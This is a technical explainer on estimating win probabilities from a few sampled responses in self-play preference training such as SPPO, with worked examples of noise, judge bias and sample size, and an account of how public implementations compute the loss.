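# Estimating win probabilities from a few sampled responses: noise, sample size and the stability of iterative preference training

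## Win probabilities and how preference training uses them

Preference training takes a language model that can already write fluent text and brings its responses closer to what people want. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses like the winner more probable. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses these comparisons to give every response a numerical score, then trains the model to produce responses that score high. A more recent group of methods skips the score and trains on the probability that a response would beat another response from the same model. Developers can't compute this probability exactly, so they estimate it from a few samples, often between two and eight per prompt, and any error in the estimate affects the trained model.

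### Samples and verdicts

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Drawing tokens at random according to these probabilities produces one response, and a second draw usually produces a different one. Researchers call the model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and write it π. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, and at 1.0 they follow the model's own probabilities unchanged. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sampled five responses per prompt at a temperature of 1.0. K is the number of sampled responses that a win probability is averaged over.

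The judge is the person or model that compares two responses. Some judges return a hard verdict, 1 if the first response is better and 0 if the second is, while others return a probability. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) connects the two by defining p as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response. A single hard verdict is then 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so estimating p accurately takes many verdicts. A judge that returns 0.7 provides this estimate in one step, if 0.7 is right.

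Wu and colleagues used PairRM, a small judge of the second kind with 0.4 billion parameters, trained on six datasets of human preferences. The model card, LLM-Blender's *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, reports that it agreed with human judgements from the MT-Bench benchmark 59 per cent of the time, compared with 63.87 per cent for GPT-4 and 34.26 per cent for random guessing. No judge could reach 100 per cent, because people disagree with one another, but at 59 per cent PairRM could still often be wrong.

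PairRM reads the prompt and both responses together. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, describe the design behind it: the network gives each of the two responses a score, and the difference between the scores, s, expresses its confidence that the first is better. Wu and colleagues turn s into a probability with the logistic function:

P(first beats second) = e^s / (1 + e^s)

A difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. The formula always gives a number between 0 and 1, but when it gives 0.73, people would not necessarily pick the first response 73 times in 100. Jiang and colleagues point out that the predicted winner can also change when the same two responses swap places in the input. They shuffled the order during training to make the model more consistent.

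### Three kinds of win probability

The simplest win probability, P(y ≻ y′), is the probability that the judge, or a randomly chosen person, prefers response y to response y′. The probabilities P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1, so if y beats y′ with probability 0.7, y′ beats y with probability 0.3.

The win probability of a response y against a policy π, written P(y ≻ π), is the average of P(y ≻ y′) over all opponents y′ that the policy could produce, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce each one. The training methods covered here need this quantity, and "win probability" without qualification refers to it.

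Also averaging over the responses y drawn from π gives the win probability of policy π against policy π′, P(π ≻ π′). Averaging this over prompts gives a single number for the pair of models. The win probability of a policy against itself is always exactly 1/2.

### Why not a single score

Reward-based training usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response one score r and sets P(y ≻ y′) equal to the logistic function of r(y) − r(y′). Chess ratings work similarly. Using one score per response is convenient, but it ties all the probabilities together. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. A must then beat C with probability of about 0.778, because the model multiplies the odds (1.5 times 2.33) regardless of what people actually think of A and C.

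Sometimes no set of scores fits. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three responses and three people, who rank the responses as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Each person has a consistent ranking, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. For a randomly chosen person, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. These combined preferences are intransitive. To match them, a Bradley-Terry model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. If the policy gives the three responses equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model predicts 1/2 for every pair. This matches each response's average win probability against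 the policy but is wrong for every pair of different responses.

Psychologists have long disputed whether individual people hold circular preferences, but the circular preferences in the table can arise from disagreement between people, even if no one person's preferences are circular. Wu and colleagues also note that PairRM can represent circular preferences because it scores pairs, so the difference between responses 1 and 2 plus the difference between 2 and 3 need not equal the difference between 1 and 3.

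The same table shows how much a win probability depends on the opponent. Suppose a policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Against this policy, A wins with probability 0.5, B with about 0.46 and C with about 0.54, because C does well against A, the most common response. Training would therefore make C more frequent. Once C is frequent, B's win probability rises because B beats C, so an estimate from an earlier policy soon goes out of date.

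Zhang and Ranganath make a more general case for win probabilities. They argue that a measure of a model based only on preference data should rise when people prefer the model's response, and should weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. They prove that only a win rate does both, up to a rescaling of the individual preference probabilities. In practice, methods that optimise win rate directly did worse than the theory suggests because the optimisation is difficult. How well the optimisation succeeded predicted the results better than the choice of objective did.

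### Training in rounds, and the game behind it

Iterative preference training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the current model generates several responses to each of many prompts, and the judge compares every pair of responses to the same prompt. Five responses make ten pairs. The developers average the results into an estimated win probability for each response, choose which responses to keep, and train the model to make the strong ones more probable and the weak ones less probable. The resulting model generates the responses for the next round. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds, splitting about 60,000 prompts into three portions so that each round used different prompts.

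The model plays against itself in this procedure, which is why it is called self-play, and its aim comes from game theory. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that their policy's response wins. The payoffs add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Munos and colleagues look for the policy with the best worst-case payoff against any opponent. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium, also called a von Neumann winner in work on preferences. No other policy beats it more than half the time on average.

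In the circular example, a policy that always answers A loses two times out of three to one that always answers C. A policy that gives A, B and C equally often has a win probability of exactly 1/2 against any policy, so the equal mixture is the equilibrium. When one response beats every other, the equilibrium is to always give that response.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium represents a divided population better than a score does. In a related example, the preferences of three groups of raters again form a circle. If the groups make up 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the population, a policy that maximises the Bradley-Terry score always gives the same response, but it jumps to a different one if the smallest group grows slightly past a third. The equilibrium gives the three responses 35, 35 and 30 per cent of the time, and these shares shift smoothly as the group sizes change. The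 contrast would usually be smaller in practice, because RLHF normally adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and with a penalty of any strength a tiny lead in score would not produce so extreme a policy.

Wu and colleagues' Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) approaches the equilibrium by making the change in a response's log-probability depend on its estimated win probability. A method that aims at the equilibrium does not necessarily converge to it. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple self-play method reaches an equilibrium with high probability, but also identifies a possible limit to the method's stability.

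Two other methods are the usual points of comparison. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) takes a pair of responses, one winner and one loser, and widens the gap between their log-probabilities relative to a reference model. Its loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model but uses the policy's log-probabilities in place of the scores, so DPO needs no separate reward model. If one response wins every recorded comparison, no finite gap minimizes the loss.

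Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets a finite gap. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived it from a different objective, which maximizes the win probability against a fixed policy minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. IPO also becomes a self-play method when every round uses fresh samples from the current model.

### Answers that grow longer

Models trained in this way tend to write longer answers over successive rounds, an effect called length drift. The judge is a likely cause. Length affects both human and machine judgements of quality, and the preference for longer answers is partly fair, since they can cover more of what the person asked. But a judge trained on human comparisons picks up the correlation and can then reward length that adds nothing. If longer responses have higher win probabilities, training makes them more common, and the next round starts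 from a model that already writes longer answers. Wu and colleagues attribute some of IPO's success under PairRM to this length bias.

The same bias affects the tests. AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used benchmark, gives the tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. The leaderboard also lists each model's average answer length, which is 2,049 characters for the baseline.

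Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that the raw win rate is sensitive to answer length. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself is 50 per cent by definition, but it fell to 22.9 per cent when the model was told to be concise and rose to 64.3 per cent when it was told to answer in as much detail as possible. To calculate a length-controlled win rate, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from which model wrote the answer, how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and the difference in length, with very large differences counting for progressively less. They then set the length term to zero and compute the win rate that the regression predicts for answers of equal length. On this measure the same two prompts gave 41.9 and 51.6 per cent.

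Agreement with Chatbot Arena, a ranking built from the votes of human users, rose from a correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the gain is suggestive at best (p = 0.07). *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that the regression can estimate the effect of length well only if it sees both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for this. The estimate is least reliable for a model whose answers have all grown long. The correction also applies only to the benchmark, so the judge that supplies the training signal is still biased.

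### An average over endless responses

Computing an exact win probability would require averaging over every response the policy could give. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^45 strings of just ten tokens, and typical answers are hundreds of tokens long, so training averages over K samples instead. Hard verdicts add further noise. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warn that with few data points a true preference of 0.8 can easily look like a certainty, and three independent verdicts would all favour the better response about half the time. A judge that returns probabilities avoids that noise, but the estimate still depends on which opponents the policy happened to produce. With K at two or five, one unusually strong or weak opponent can shift it a long way. How large that error is, and whether it still matters after several rounds of training, are open questions.

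## One response judged against two, five and twenty others: a worked example

In this example, a response y to one prompt has a true win probability p of 0.7. The developers don't know p. They have K sampled responses, including y, and the judge's verdicts on them. We first assume that the judge returns hard verdicts and has no systematic bias.

### The estimate and how far it errs

The estimate is the average of y's verdicts against all K responses. One of the K is y itself, and this self-comparison counts as a tie, worth 1/2:

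estimate = (1/2 + number of wins) / K

At K = 2, then, y meets only one real opponent. At K = 5 it meets four, and at K = 20 nineteen.

Each real opponent gives y a win with probability p, so the expected number of wins is (K − 1)p. Putting this into the formula and rearranging gives the mean of the estimate:

mean = 1/2 + ((K − 1)/K)(p − 1/2)

A single hard verdict has variance p(1 − p). The K − 1 verdicts are independent, so their variances add up, and the self-comparison adds nothing because it never changes. Dividing the total by K divides its variance by K²:

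variance = p(1 − p)(K − 1)/K²

For p = 0.7 the two formulas give the following results.

| K | Possible estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of an estimate below 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.025 to 0.975 in steps of 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 3% |

Using few samples therefore adds noise and pulls the estimate towards 1/2. The pull is (p − 1/2)/K, or 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 for K = 2, 5 and 20. It shrinks as 1/K, while the noise shrinks only as roughly 1/√K, so at K = 20 the noise is about ten times as large as the pull.

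The estimates are also coarse. At K = 2 every winner gets 0.75, whether its true win probability is 0.55 or 0.95. At K = 5 the estimate for y is exactly right 41 per cent of the time. It is 0.9 in 24 per cent of cases, 0.5 in 26 per cent, and 0.1 or 0.3 in the remaining 8 per cent.

The typical error (the root mean square, combining noise and pull) is 0.25 at K = 2, 0.19 at K = 5 and 0.10 at K = 20. Guessing 1/2 without consulting the judge would be off by 0.20. By this measure, one hard verdict is worse than none for a response like y, and four are barely better. But a constant guess of 1/2 would be useless for training because it gives good and bad responses the same score, while even a single verdict correctly favours y 70 per cent of the time.

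### Leaving out the self-comparison

Developers can remove the pull by dropping the self-comparison and dividing the number of wins by K − 1. The mean is then exactly 0.7 at every K, but the standard deviation rises from 0.23 to 0.46 at K = 2, from 0.18 to 0.23 at K = 5, and from 0.10 to 0.11 at K = 20. At K = 2, the only possible estimates are then 0 and 1.

For y, this makes the estimate worse at all three sample sizes, because it adds more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. It helps only for very strong or very weak responses, which at K = 2 means a true win probability above about 0.93 or below about 0.07.

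Both versions contain the same information. Dropping the self-comparison multiplies the estimate's distance from 1/2 by K/(K − 1), which is 2 at K = 2 and 1.25 at K = 5, but doesn't change the order of the responses. The choice matters to a training method that uses the size of the estimate, but not to one that uses only which response ranked first.

Statisticians have studied averages over pairs since the 1940s. They call an average that leaves out self-pairs a U-statistic (the U stands for "unbiased") and one that keeps them a V-statistic. The familiar choice between dividing by n − 1 and dividing by n when calculating a variance is an instance of the same difference. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, give the standard definition for pairs, which averages a function h over every pair of different sample members:

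U = (1/(n(n − 1))) × the sum of h(X_i, X_j) over all i ≠ j

For one fixed response, the estimate is an ordinary average over its opponents. The theory of U-statistics becomes useful when all K responses are judged against one another.

### Opponents, verdicts and the judge

The noise in the table comes partly from the draw of opponents and partly from the randomness of the verdicts.

Suppose y beats half of the policy's responses with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, for an average of 0.7. The variance of one verdict is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The choice of opponent contributes 0.04 of this, because 0.9 and 0.5 are each 0.2 away from the average, and 0.2² = 0.04. The randomness of the verdict against a given opponent contributes the other 0.17, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is about four-fifths of the variance.

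A judge that returns the probabilities 0.9 and 0.5 instead of hard verdicts removes the 0.17 of variance that comes from random verdicts. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.23 to 0.10 at K = 2, from 0.18 to 0.08 at K = 5 and from 0.10 to 0.04 at K = 20. An estimate from two samples with probabilities varies no more than one from twenty samples with hard verdicts, but it is less accurate because the pull towards 1/2 is unchanged. At K = 2, this bias is as large as the remaining standard deviation.

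How much noise the probabilities remove depends on the prompt. If y had a 0.7 probability of beating each opponent, using the probabilities would remove all the noise. If y always beat 70 per cent of the policy's responses and always lost to the rest, it would remove none, because each verdict would already be certain.

Jiang and colleagues offer some practical support for keeping the judge's confidence scores. When they ranked candidate responses with PairRanker, the design behind PairRM, adding up these scores worked much better than counting wins. They tested how well candidates were ranked, though, not the accuracy of win probabilities. General-purpose language models can also supply probabilities. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (2024) computes them from the model's logits, the raw scores that determine how probable each next token is.

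Many judges still return a single verdict, and these verdicts vary from one run to the next. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each, on 29 tasks. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. The rate varied widely between tasks. The median task for each judge had a rate of 4 or 6 per cent, but eight tasks exceeded 20 per cent. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes disagreement more likely, though responses from a single policy are often close in quality too. The study also randomised the order of the two responses, so some of the variation may come from order rather than chance.

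Setting the judge's temperature to 0 makes its verdicts more repeatable. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1. But *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that verdicts on individual items flipped even at temperature 0 with judges from two model families, although the same candidate model came out ahead overall in all ten runs.

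A perfectly repeatable judge can also make the estimate worse. Suppose people prefer y to every opponent with probability 0.7, and the judge always returns the majority's choice. Then y wins every comparison, and its estimate is 0.9 at K = 5 and 0.975 at K = 20, further from 0.7 as the sample grows. The estimate systematically understates how divided people are. Repeating a random verdict and taking the majority has the same effect. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial verdict with 95 per cent probability. For estimating a win probability, averaging those 11 verdicts is better than taking their majority.

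Judge error is the error that would remain with infinitely many opponents and verdicts. If the judge gives y an average of 0.8 where people would give it 0.7, more samples bring the estimate closer to 0.8. At K = 3 the mean is exactly 0.7 because the pull towards 1/2 cancels the judge's overestimate, so raising K would make the average estimate worse. Repeatable verdicts don't rule out judge error either, since two of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested were almost perfectly consistent across runs while strongly favouring one position in the prompt.

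### Choosing the best of five

So far y has been a fixed response. Many methods instead keep the best and worst of the K responses, and they introduce another bias by using the same comparisons both to choose these two responses and to estimate their win probabilities.

Suppose the policy's responses have a strict ordering, and the judge always prefers the better of two. The best of five beats its four rivals, so its estimate is (1/2 + 4)/5 = 0.9. Its true win probability is the share of all the policy's possible responses that it beats. For a response sampled at random, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Five such shares divide the range into six gaps of equal average length, so the highest share averages 5/6, or about 0.83, and the estimate is about 0.07 too high on average. The worst of the five gets an estimate of 0.1, while its true win probability averages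 1/6, or about 0.17.

| K | Estimate for the best | Average true value of the best | Estimated gap, best to worst | Average true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

This is consistent with the pull towards 1/2, which describes the average estimate for a fixed response, such as 0.66 at K = 5 for a true value of 0.7. But a response that came top of its group probably did so partly because the policy produced weak rivals, so its estimate is too high.

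The self-comparison reduces this second bias. Without it, the best response would get an estimate of 1 at every K. But it supplies only half of the correction needed for a strict ordering. Counting the tie twice changes the estimate to (number of wins + 1)/(K + 1), which gives the best of five exactly 5/6 and gives the right average for every other rank. A different pattern of preferences would need a different correction, so this one doesn't work in general.

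Random verdicts make selection more misleading. Suppose all the responses are equally good and the judge tosses a fair coin for each pair. Every true win probability is 1/2, but the highest estimate averages 0.75 at K = 2 and 0.76 at K = 5. Five samples do no better than two because, although each estimate is less noisy, more responses have a chance to get lucky. At K = 20 the highest estimate still averages about 0.7. A judge that returned 0.5 for each pair would avoid this problem.

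Developers could also remove the selection bias by choosing the best response with one set of opponents and estimating its win probability with another. If both sets came from the current policy, lucky results against the first set would not inflate the second estimate. This method would require extra responses and judge calls for every prompt.

### Why the estimates for one prompt average 1/2

The K estimates for a prompt are not independent. If the judge is consistent when the order is swapped, each pair of responses adds exactly 1 to the total score across all K responses. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the K self-comparisons add 1/2 each, so the total is K(K − 1)/2 + K/2 = K²/2. Each estimate is one response's share of this total divided by K, so the K estimates average 1/2.

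This holds for any K and any set of responses, however good or bad they are. Suppose the responses have a strict ordering and the policy happens to produce five with true win probabilities of 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, which average 0.71. Their estimates are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, as they would be for any other five. The response with a true value of 0.55 beats most of what the policy produces, but its estimate of 0.1 places it among the worst, because an estimate from shared samples measures how a response ranks within its group.

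A result from U-statistic theory makes this more precise. The Hoeffding decomposition, which Zhou and colleagues set out in their paper, splits a function of two random items into an overall average, a part due to each item alone and a remainder due to the combination. Applied to a single comparison, it gives

P(y ≻ y′) = 1/2 + (p − 1/2) − (p′ − 1/2) + remainder

where p and p′ are the win probabilities of y and y′ against the policy. Averaging over the real opponents shows that the estimate for y is too low by about as much as those opponents are stronger than average. In the group of five, the four opponents of the 0.70 response have an average true value of 0.71. The formula without its remainder predicts an estimate of 0.49 when the self-comparison is left out, close to the actual 0.5.

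The number of comparisons also overstates how much the developers know, because responses share opponents. Medical statisticians have the same problem when they compare every patient in a treatment group with every patient in a control group. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) calculates the variance from participants' averages because each participant appears in many pairs. In a numerical example, *Adjusted Win Ratio with Stratification* (2019) compares 100 random numbers from one distribution with 500 from another. The true win probability is 0.673, and the estimate is 0.643 with a standard error of 0.036. Treating the 50,000 pairs as independent would give a standard error of about 0.002, some 17 times too small. Likewise, the 190 pairs among twenty responses provide far less information than 190 independent comparisons would.

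The average of 1/2 depends on the judge being consistent when the two responses swap places, and language-model judges often aren't. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in model responses, tested eight judges with the responses in both orders. On average, 31.4 per cent of verdicts were inconsistent between the two orders, and the most consistent judge's rate was 24.4 per cent.

If the judge raises the win probability of whichever response comes first by a constant b, and the developers always put the response they are estimating first, the K estimates average 1/2 + b(K − 1)/K. Norman and colleagues measured position bias on MT-Bench for 21 judges and found values ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. At K = 5, the larger value would move the average by about 0.15.

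Calling the judge once per pair and giving the other response 1 minus the result forces the average back to 1/2 but doesn't remove the bias. A response that always came first would still gain 0.15, and one that always came second would lose 0.15. Running both orders and averaging cancels a constant bias. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) uses a version of this for hard verdicts, giving each item half a point when the two orders produce conflicting answers.

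Developers can't safely replace the second run with a correction measured elsewhere, because position bias varies with the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response in 21 of Yagubyan's 29 tasks, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it usually favoured the second on summaries from the SummEval dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' tests on MT-Bench, but its verdicts depended on order in 908 comparisons in the SummEval tests. In 794 of these, it chose whichever response came second.

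### The cost in responses and judge calls

A group of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of judge calls. The last two columns below show the totals for 60,000 prompts, about as many as Wu and colleagues used.

| K | Pairs per prompt | Calls per prompt, both orders | Responses for 60,000 prompts | Pairs for 60,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
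| 2 | 1 | 2 | 120,000 | 60,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 1.2 million | 11.4 million |

Going from five samples to twenty cuts the standard deviation for y from 0.18 to 0.10, but requires four times as many responses and 19 times as many comparisons. Whether the responses or the comparisons take more compute depends on the judge. With a small judge such as PairRM, the responses probably take more, because the judge processes a pair in a single pass while the policy needs a pass for every token it generates. With a large judge that reasons before each verdict, the comparisons could easily take more.

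If the responses share opponents, five are enough to give each one four opponents, instead of the 25 needed if each had its own. Sharing also makes good use of the sample. As *On Medians of (Randomized) Pairwise Means* (2022) explains, the average over all pairs has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate of a pairwise mean, and splitting the sample into separate pairs gives a considerably higher variance.

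Some methods use fewer judge calls but can lose part of the result. Jiang and colleagues can find a single best candidate in K − 1 comparisons by matching each winner against the next candidate, but this leaves the other candidates without an estimate. *Aligning with Human Judgement* notes that if the judge's preferences are never circular, a sorting algorithm can rank all the candidates using on the order of K log K comparisons. That ranking determines every comparison when verdicts are hard and consistent, but it isn't enough when the judge gives probabilities or its preferences are circular.

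*Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie and Fathullah, 2024) treats each comparison as evidence about the difference between two scores. When there are many candidates, its method performs similarly with as few as 2 per cent of the comparisons as with all of them. The method assumes that one score per response describes the preferences. It also offers little at the sample sizes common in preference training, because 2 per cent of ten pairs is less than one comparison.

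Developers with a fixed budget can also spend it on more prompts. A budget of 300,000 responses covers five samples for each of 60,000 prompts, or two for each of 150,000. Random errors differ from prompt to prompt, so they partly cancel when the model learns patterns that many prompts share. Adding prompts doesn't cancel the pull towards 1/2 or the judge's systematic errors.

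## How Self-Play Preference Optimization uses the estimate

SPPO uses the size of each estimated win probability as well as the ranking. The estimate for a response sets a target for how much training should change the response's log-probability. The target multiplies any error in the estimate by a constant, which Wu and colleagues (ICLR 2025) set to 1,000. They derive the targets from an older rule for playing a game repeatedly.

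### The multiplicative-weights update

Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analysed the rule in 1999. A player has a probability for every available move and, after each round, multiplies it by a factor that grows with how well the move did. In SPPO the moves are responses and the opponent is the current policy itself. If π_t is the policy in round t, the next policy is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) × e^(η P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t

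The step size η (eta) controls how strongly a win probability affects the next policy. Z_t is the normalizing factor, the average of e^(ηP) over responses drawn from π_t. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier circular example, where A, B and C had win probabilities of 0.5, 0.46 and 0.54, one update with η = 10 changes A's share of the distribution from 50 to 48 per cent, B's from 25 to 16 and C's from 25 to 36. With η = 1,000, C's share would be almost 100 per cent after one update.

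### From the update to a loss

A language model has no table of probabilities for whole responses, so developers can't carry out this multiplication directly. They can train the model towards the same result. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z_t

The left side is the log-ratio, the change in the response's log-probability over the round. It is easy to compute for any given response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens under the new model and under the old one. SPPO minimizes the squared difference between the two sides, with an estimate in place of P and η/2 in place of log Z_t:

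loss = (log(π_θ(y) / π_t(y)) − η(estimate − 1/2))²

Here π_θ is the model in training, and π_t is a frozen copy of it from the start of the round. The target is η(estimate − 1/2), so a response's probability should stay the same if it wins half its comparisons, rise if it wins more and fall if it wins fewer.

DPO constrains only the gap between two responses, so training can widen that gap while both become less likely. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, notes that DPO typically works by making the losing response less likely rather than the winning one more likely. SPPO gives each response its own target, which Wu and colleagues present as an advantage because the loss directly rewards raising the winner's probability.

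### Replacing the normalizing factor

Estimating log Z_t properly would take a lot of computation, because developers would need a second set of responses for every prompt and would have to compare each response with the K opponents. The estimate would also be poor, because at large η a few very strong responses dominate the average of e^(ηP), and a small sample would probably miss them.

Wu and colleagues justify the constant η/2 in their Appendix A by considering two extremes. In the "disordered" case, a fair coin decides which response in each pair is better. With many opponents, every response then wins about half its comparisons, so every win probability approaches 1/2 and log Z_t approaches η/2. In the "ordered" case the responses have a strict ranking, and their win probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average of e^(ηp) over that range is (e^η − 1)/η, so

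log Z_t = log((e^η − 1)/η)

which is close to η − log η when η is large.

In the ordered case, log Z_t is 0.54 at η = 1 and 993 at η = 1,000, while the replacement gives 0.5 and 500. The true value always lies between η/2 and η, because a policy's responses have an average win probability of 1/2 against the policy itself. The replacement is therefore the lowest value log Z_t can take, and it can be far too low at η = 1,000.

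With the exact constant, however, only responses with a true win probability above 0.993 would get a positive target in the ordered case at η = 1,000. The best of five responses, with an estimated win probability of 0.9, would have a target of −93 and the worst a target of −893, so training would lower the probability of even the best response. With η/2 as the constant, their targets are +400 and −400. The gap between them is 800 either way, because the constant is the same for every response to a prompt.

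The constant works as a baseline, like the average reward that reinforcement learning methods often subtract. If developers trained on every sampled response, changing the baseline would not alter the expected gradient at the start of a round, because raising the log-probability of every response in proportion to how often it occurs has no net effect. The baseline does matter when they train on only the best and worst responses. If the judge is consistent, the five estimates for a prompt average 1/2, so with a baseline of η/2 the five targets add up to zero before selection.

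### A round with five samples

Each round used about 20,000 prompts, with five responses per prompt. Wu and colleagues estimated each response's win probability, counting its comparison with itself, and kept only the responses with the highest and lowest estimates for each prompt. About 40,000 of the roughly 100,000 responses in a round therefore entered the loss, while the rest were used only as opponents in estimating the win probabilities.

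The targets depend on K even when the judge's verdicts do not. The table shows the winner's and loser's targets at η = 1,000, first under hard verdicts and then with a judge that gives the winner a win probability of 0.73 against every opponent and the loser 0.27.

| Estimate | Winner's estimate, hard verdicts | Targets, hard verdicts | Targets, judge at 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 5, with self-comparison | 0.90 | ±400 | ±184 |
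| K = 2, with self-comparison | 0.75 | ±250 | ±115 |
| Single pair, no self-comparison | 1.00 | ±500 | ±230 |

The last row comes from a version of the loss that Wu and colleagues write out to compare SPPO with DPO and IPO. Two samples can produce smaller or larger targets than five, depending on whether the developers count the self-comparison. Changing K without adjusting η therefore changes both the size of the targets and their noise.

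Many of these targets are impossible to reach. A target of +400 means multiplying a response's probability by e^400, or roughly 10^174. If a response has 400 tokens and the model gave each one a probability of 0.6, its log-probability is about −204, so it can rise by at most 204. A target of −400 is possible, since each token's log-probability only has to fall by 1 on average. The model can therefore reach the targets for losing responses, but often not for winning ones.

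In practice, the target mainly affects the size of the gradient. At the start of a round the log-ratio is 0, so the difference in the loss equals the target, and the gradient is proportional to it. Training stops long before the log-ratio gets near 400. Optimizers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which cancels much of the effect of multiplying every target by the same number. The difference between ±250 and ±400 may therefore matter less than it appears to in the table.

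### What public implementations compute

TRL, Hugging Face's library for this kind of training, implements the single-pair version with hard verdicts as a loss called "sppo_hard". The loss labels the winner 1 and the loser 0, whatever the judge's confidence, and trains their rewards toward +1/2 and −1/2. The reward is β times the log-ratio, so β takes the place of 1/η and the log-ratio targets are ±1/(2β).

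With TRL's default β of 0.1, the targets are ±5. To get ±500, a user would have to set β to 0.001. A target of +5 means making a response about 150 times as probable, which for a long answer takes a change in log-probability of about 0.01 per token. The model can reach that target, and if it overshoots, the loss reverses the change. With targets of ±500, the model doesn't get that far, so the loss keeps pushing the log-probability in the same direction.

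EasyDeL, a separate training library, has a loss of the same name. Zare Chavoshi's *Source code for easydel.trainers.direct_preference_optimization_trainer._fn* (2025) shows the formula

loss = (a − 0.5/β)² + (b + 0.5/β)²

where a and b are the log-ratios of the winner and the loser. It includes no self-comparison and no win probability from the judge, and it also has a default β of 0.1.

In both libraries, K can affect only which two responses enter the training data. Hard labels remove errors in the size of the estimate but give errors in its direction the largest possible effect on the targets. At β = 0.001, one unlucky verdict that puts the better response second changes its target from +500 to −500. If the targets used the judge's probabilities instead, both responses in a near-tie would have targets close to zero.

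The third implementation is in verl, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning on language models. verl's *Recipe* reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 46.6 to 65.6 on the MATH benchmark after 20 epochs (passes over the prompts), with the caution that verl's scoring may not match the official method. The recipe's documentation specifies neither K nor the form of the loss, so the gain is little evidence of how noisy estimates affect SPPO. Someone who reports using "SPPO" could have used targets of ±5, ±250, ±400 or ±500, or smaller ones that depend on the judge's confidence.

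### Why random errors may do little harm

For a single response, the noise is larger than the signal. With a true win probability of 0.7 and hard verdicts, the target at K = 5 averages 160 with a standard deviation of 183. At K = 2 it averages 100 with a standard deviation of 229.

A squared loss tolerates this kind of error well. Write r for the log-ratio and t + e for the target, where t is the average target and e is a random error with mean zero. The gradient of (r − t − e)² is

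2(r − t − e) × gradient of r

The error e appears only once in the gradient, multiplied by a quantity that doesn't depend on it. This term averages to zero over many draws of opponents and verdicts, so the expected gradient is the same as it would be without noise. The noise raises the expected loss by the variance of e, but this increase is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which model has the lowest expected loss.

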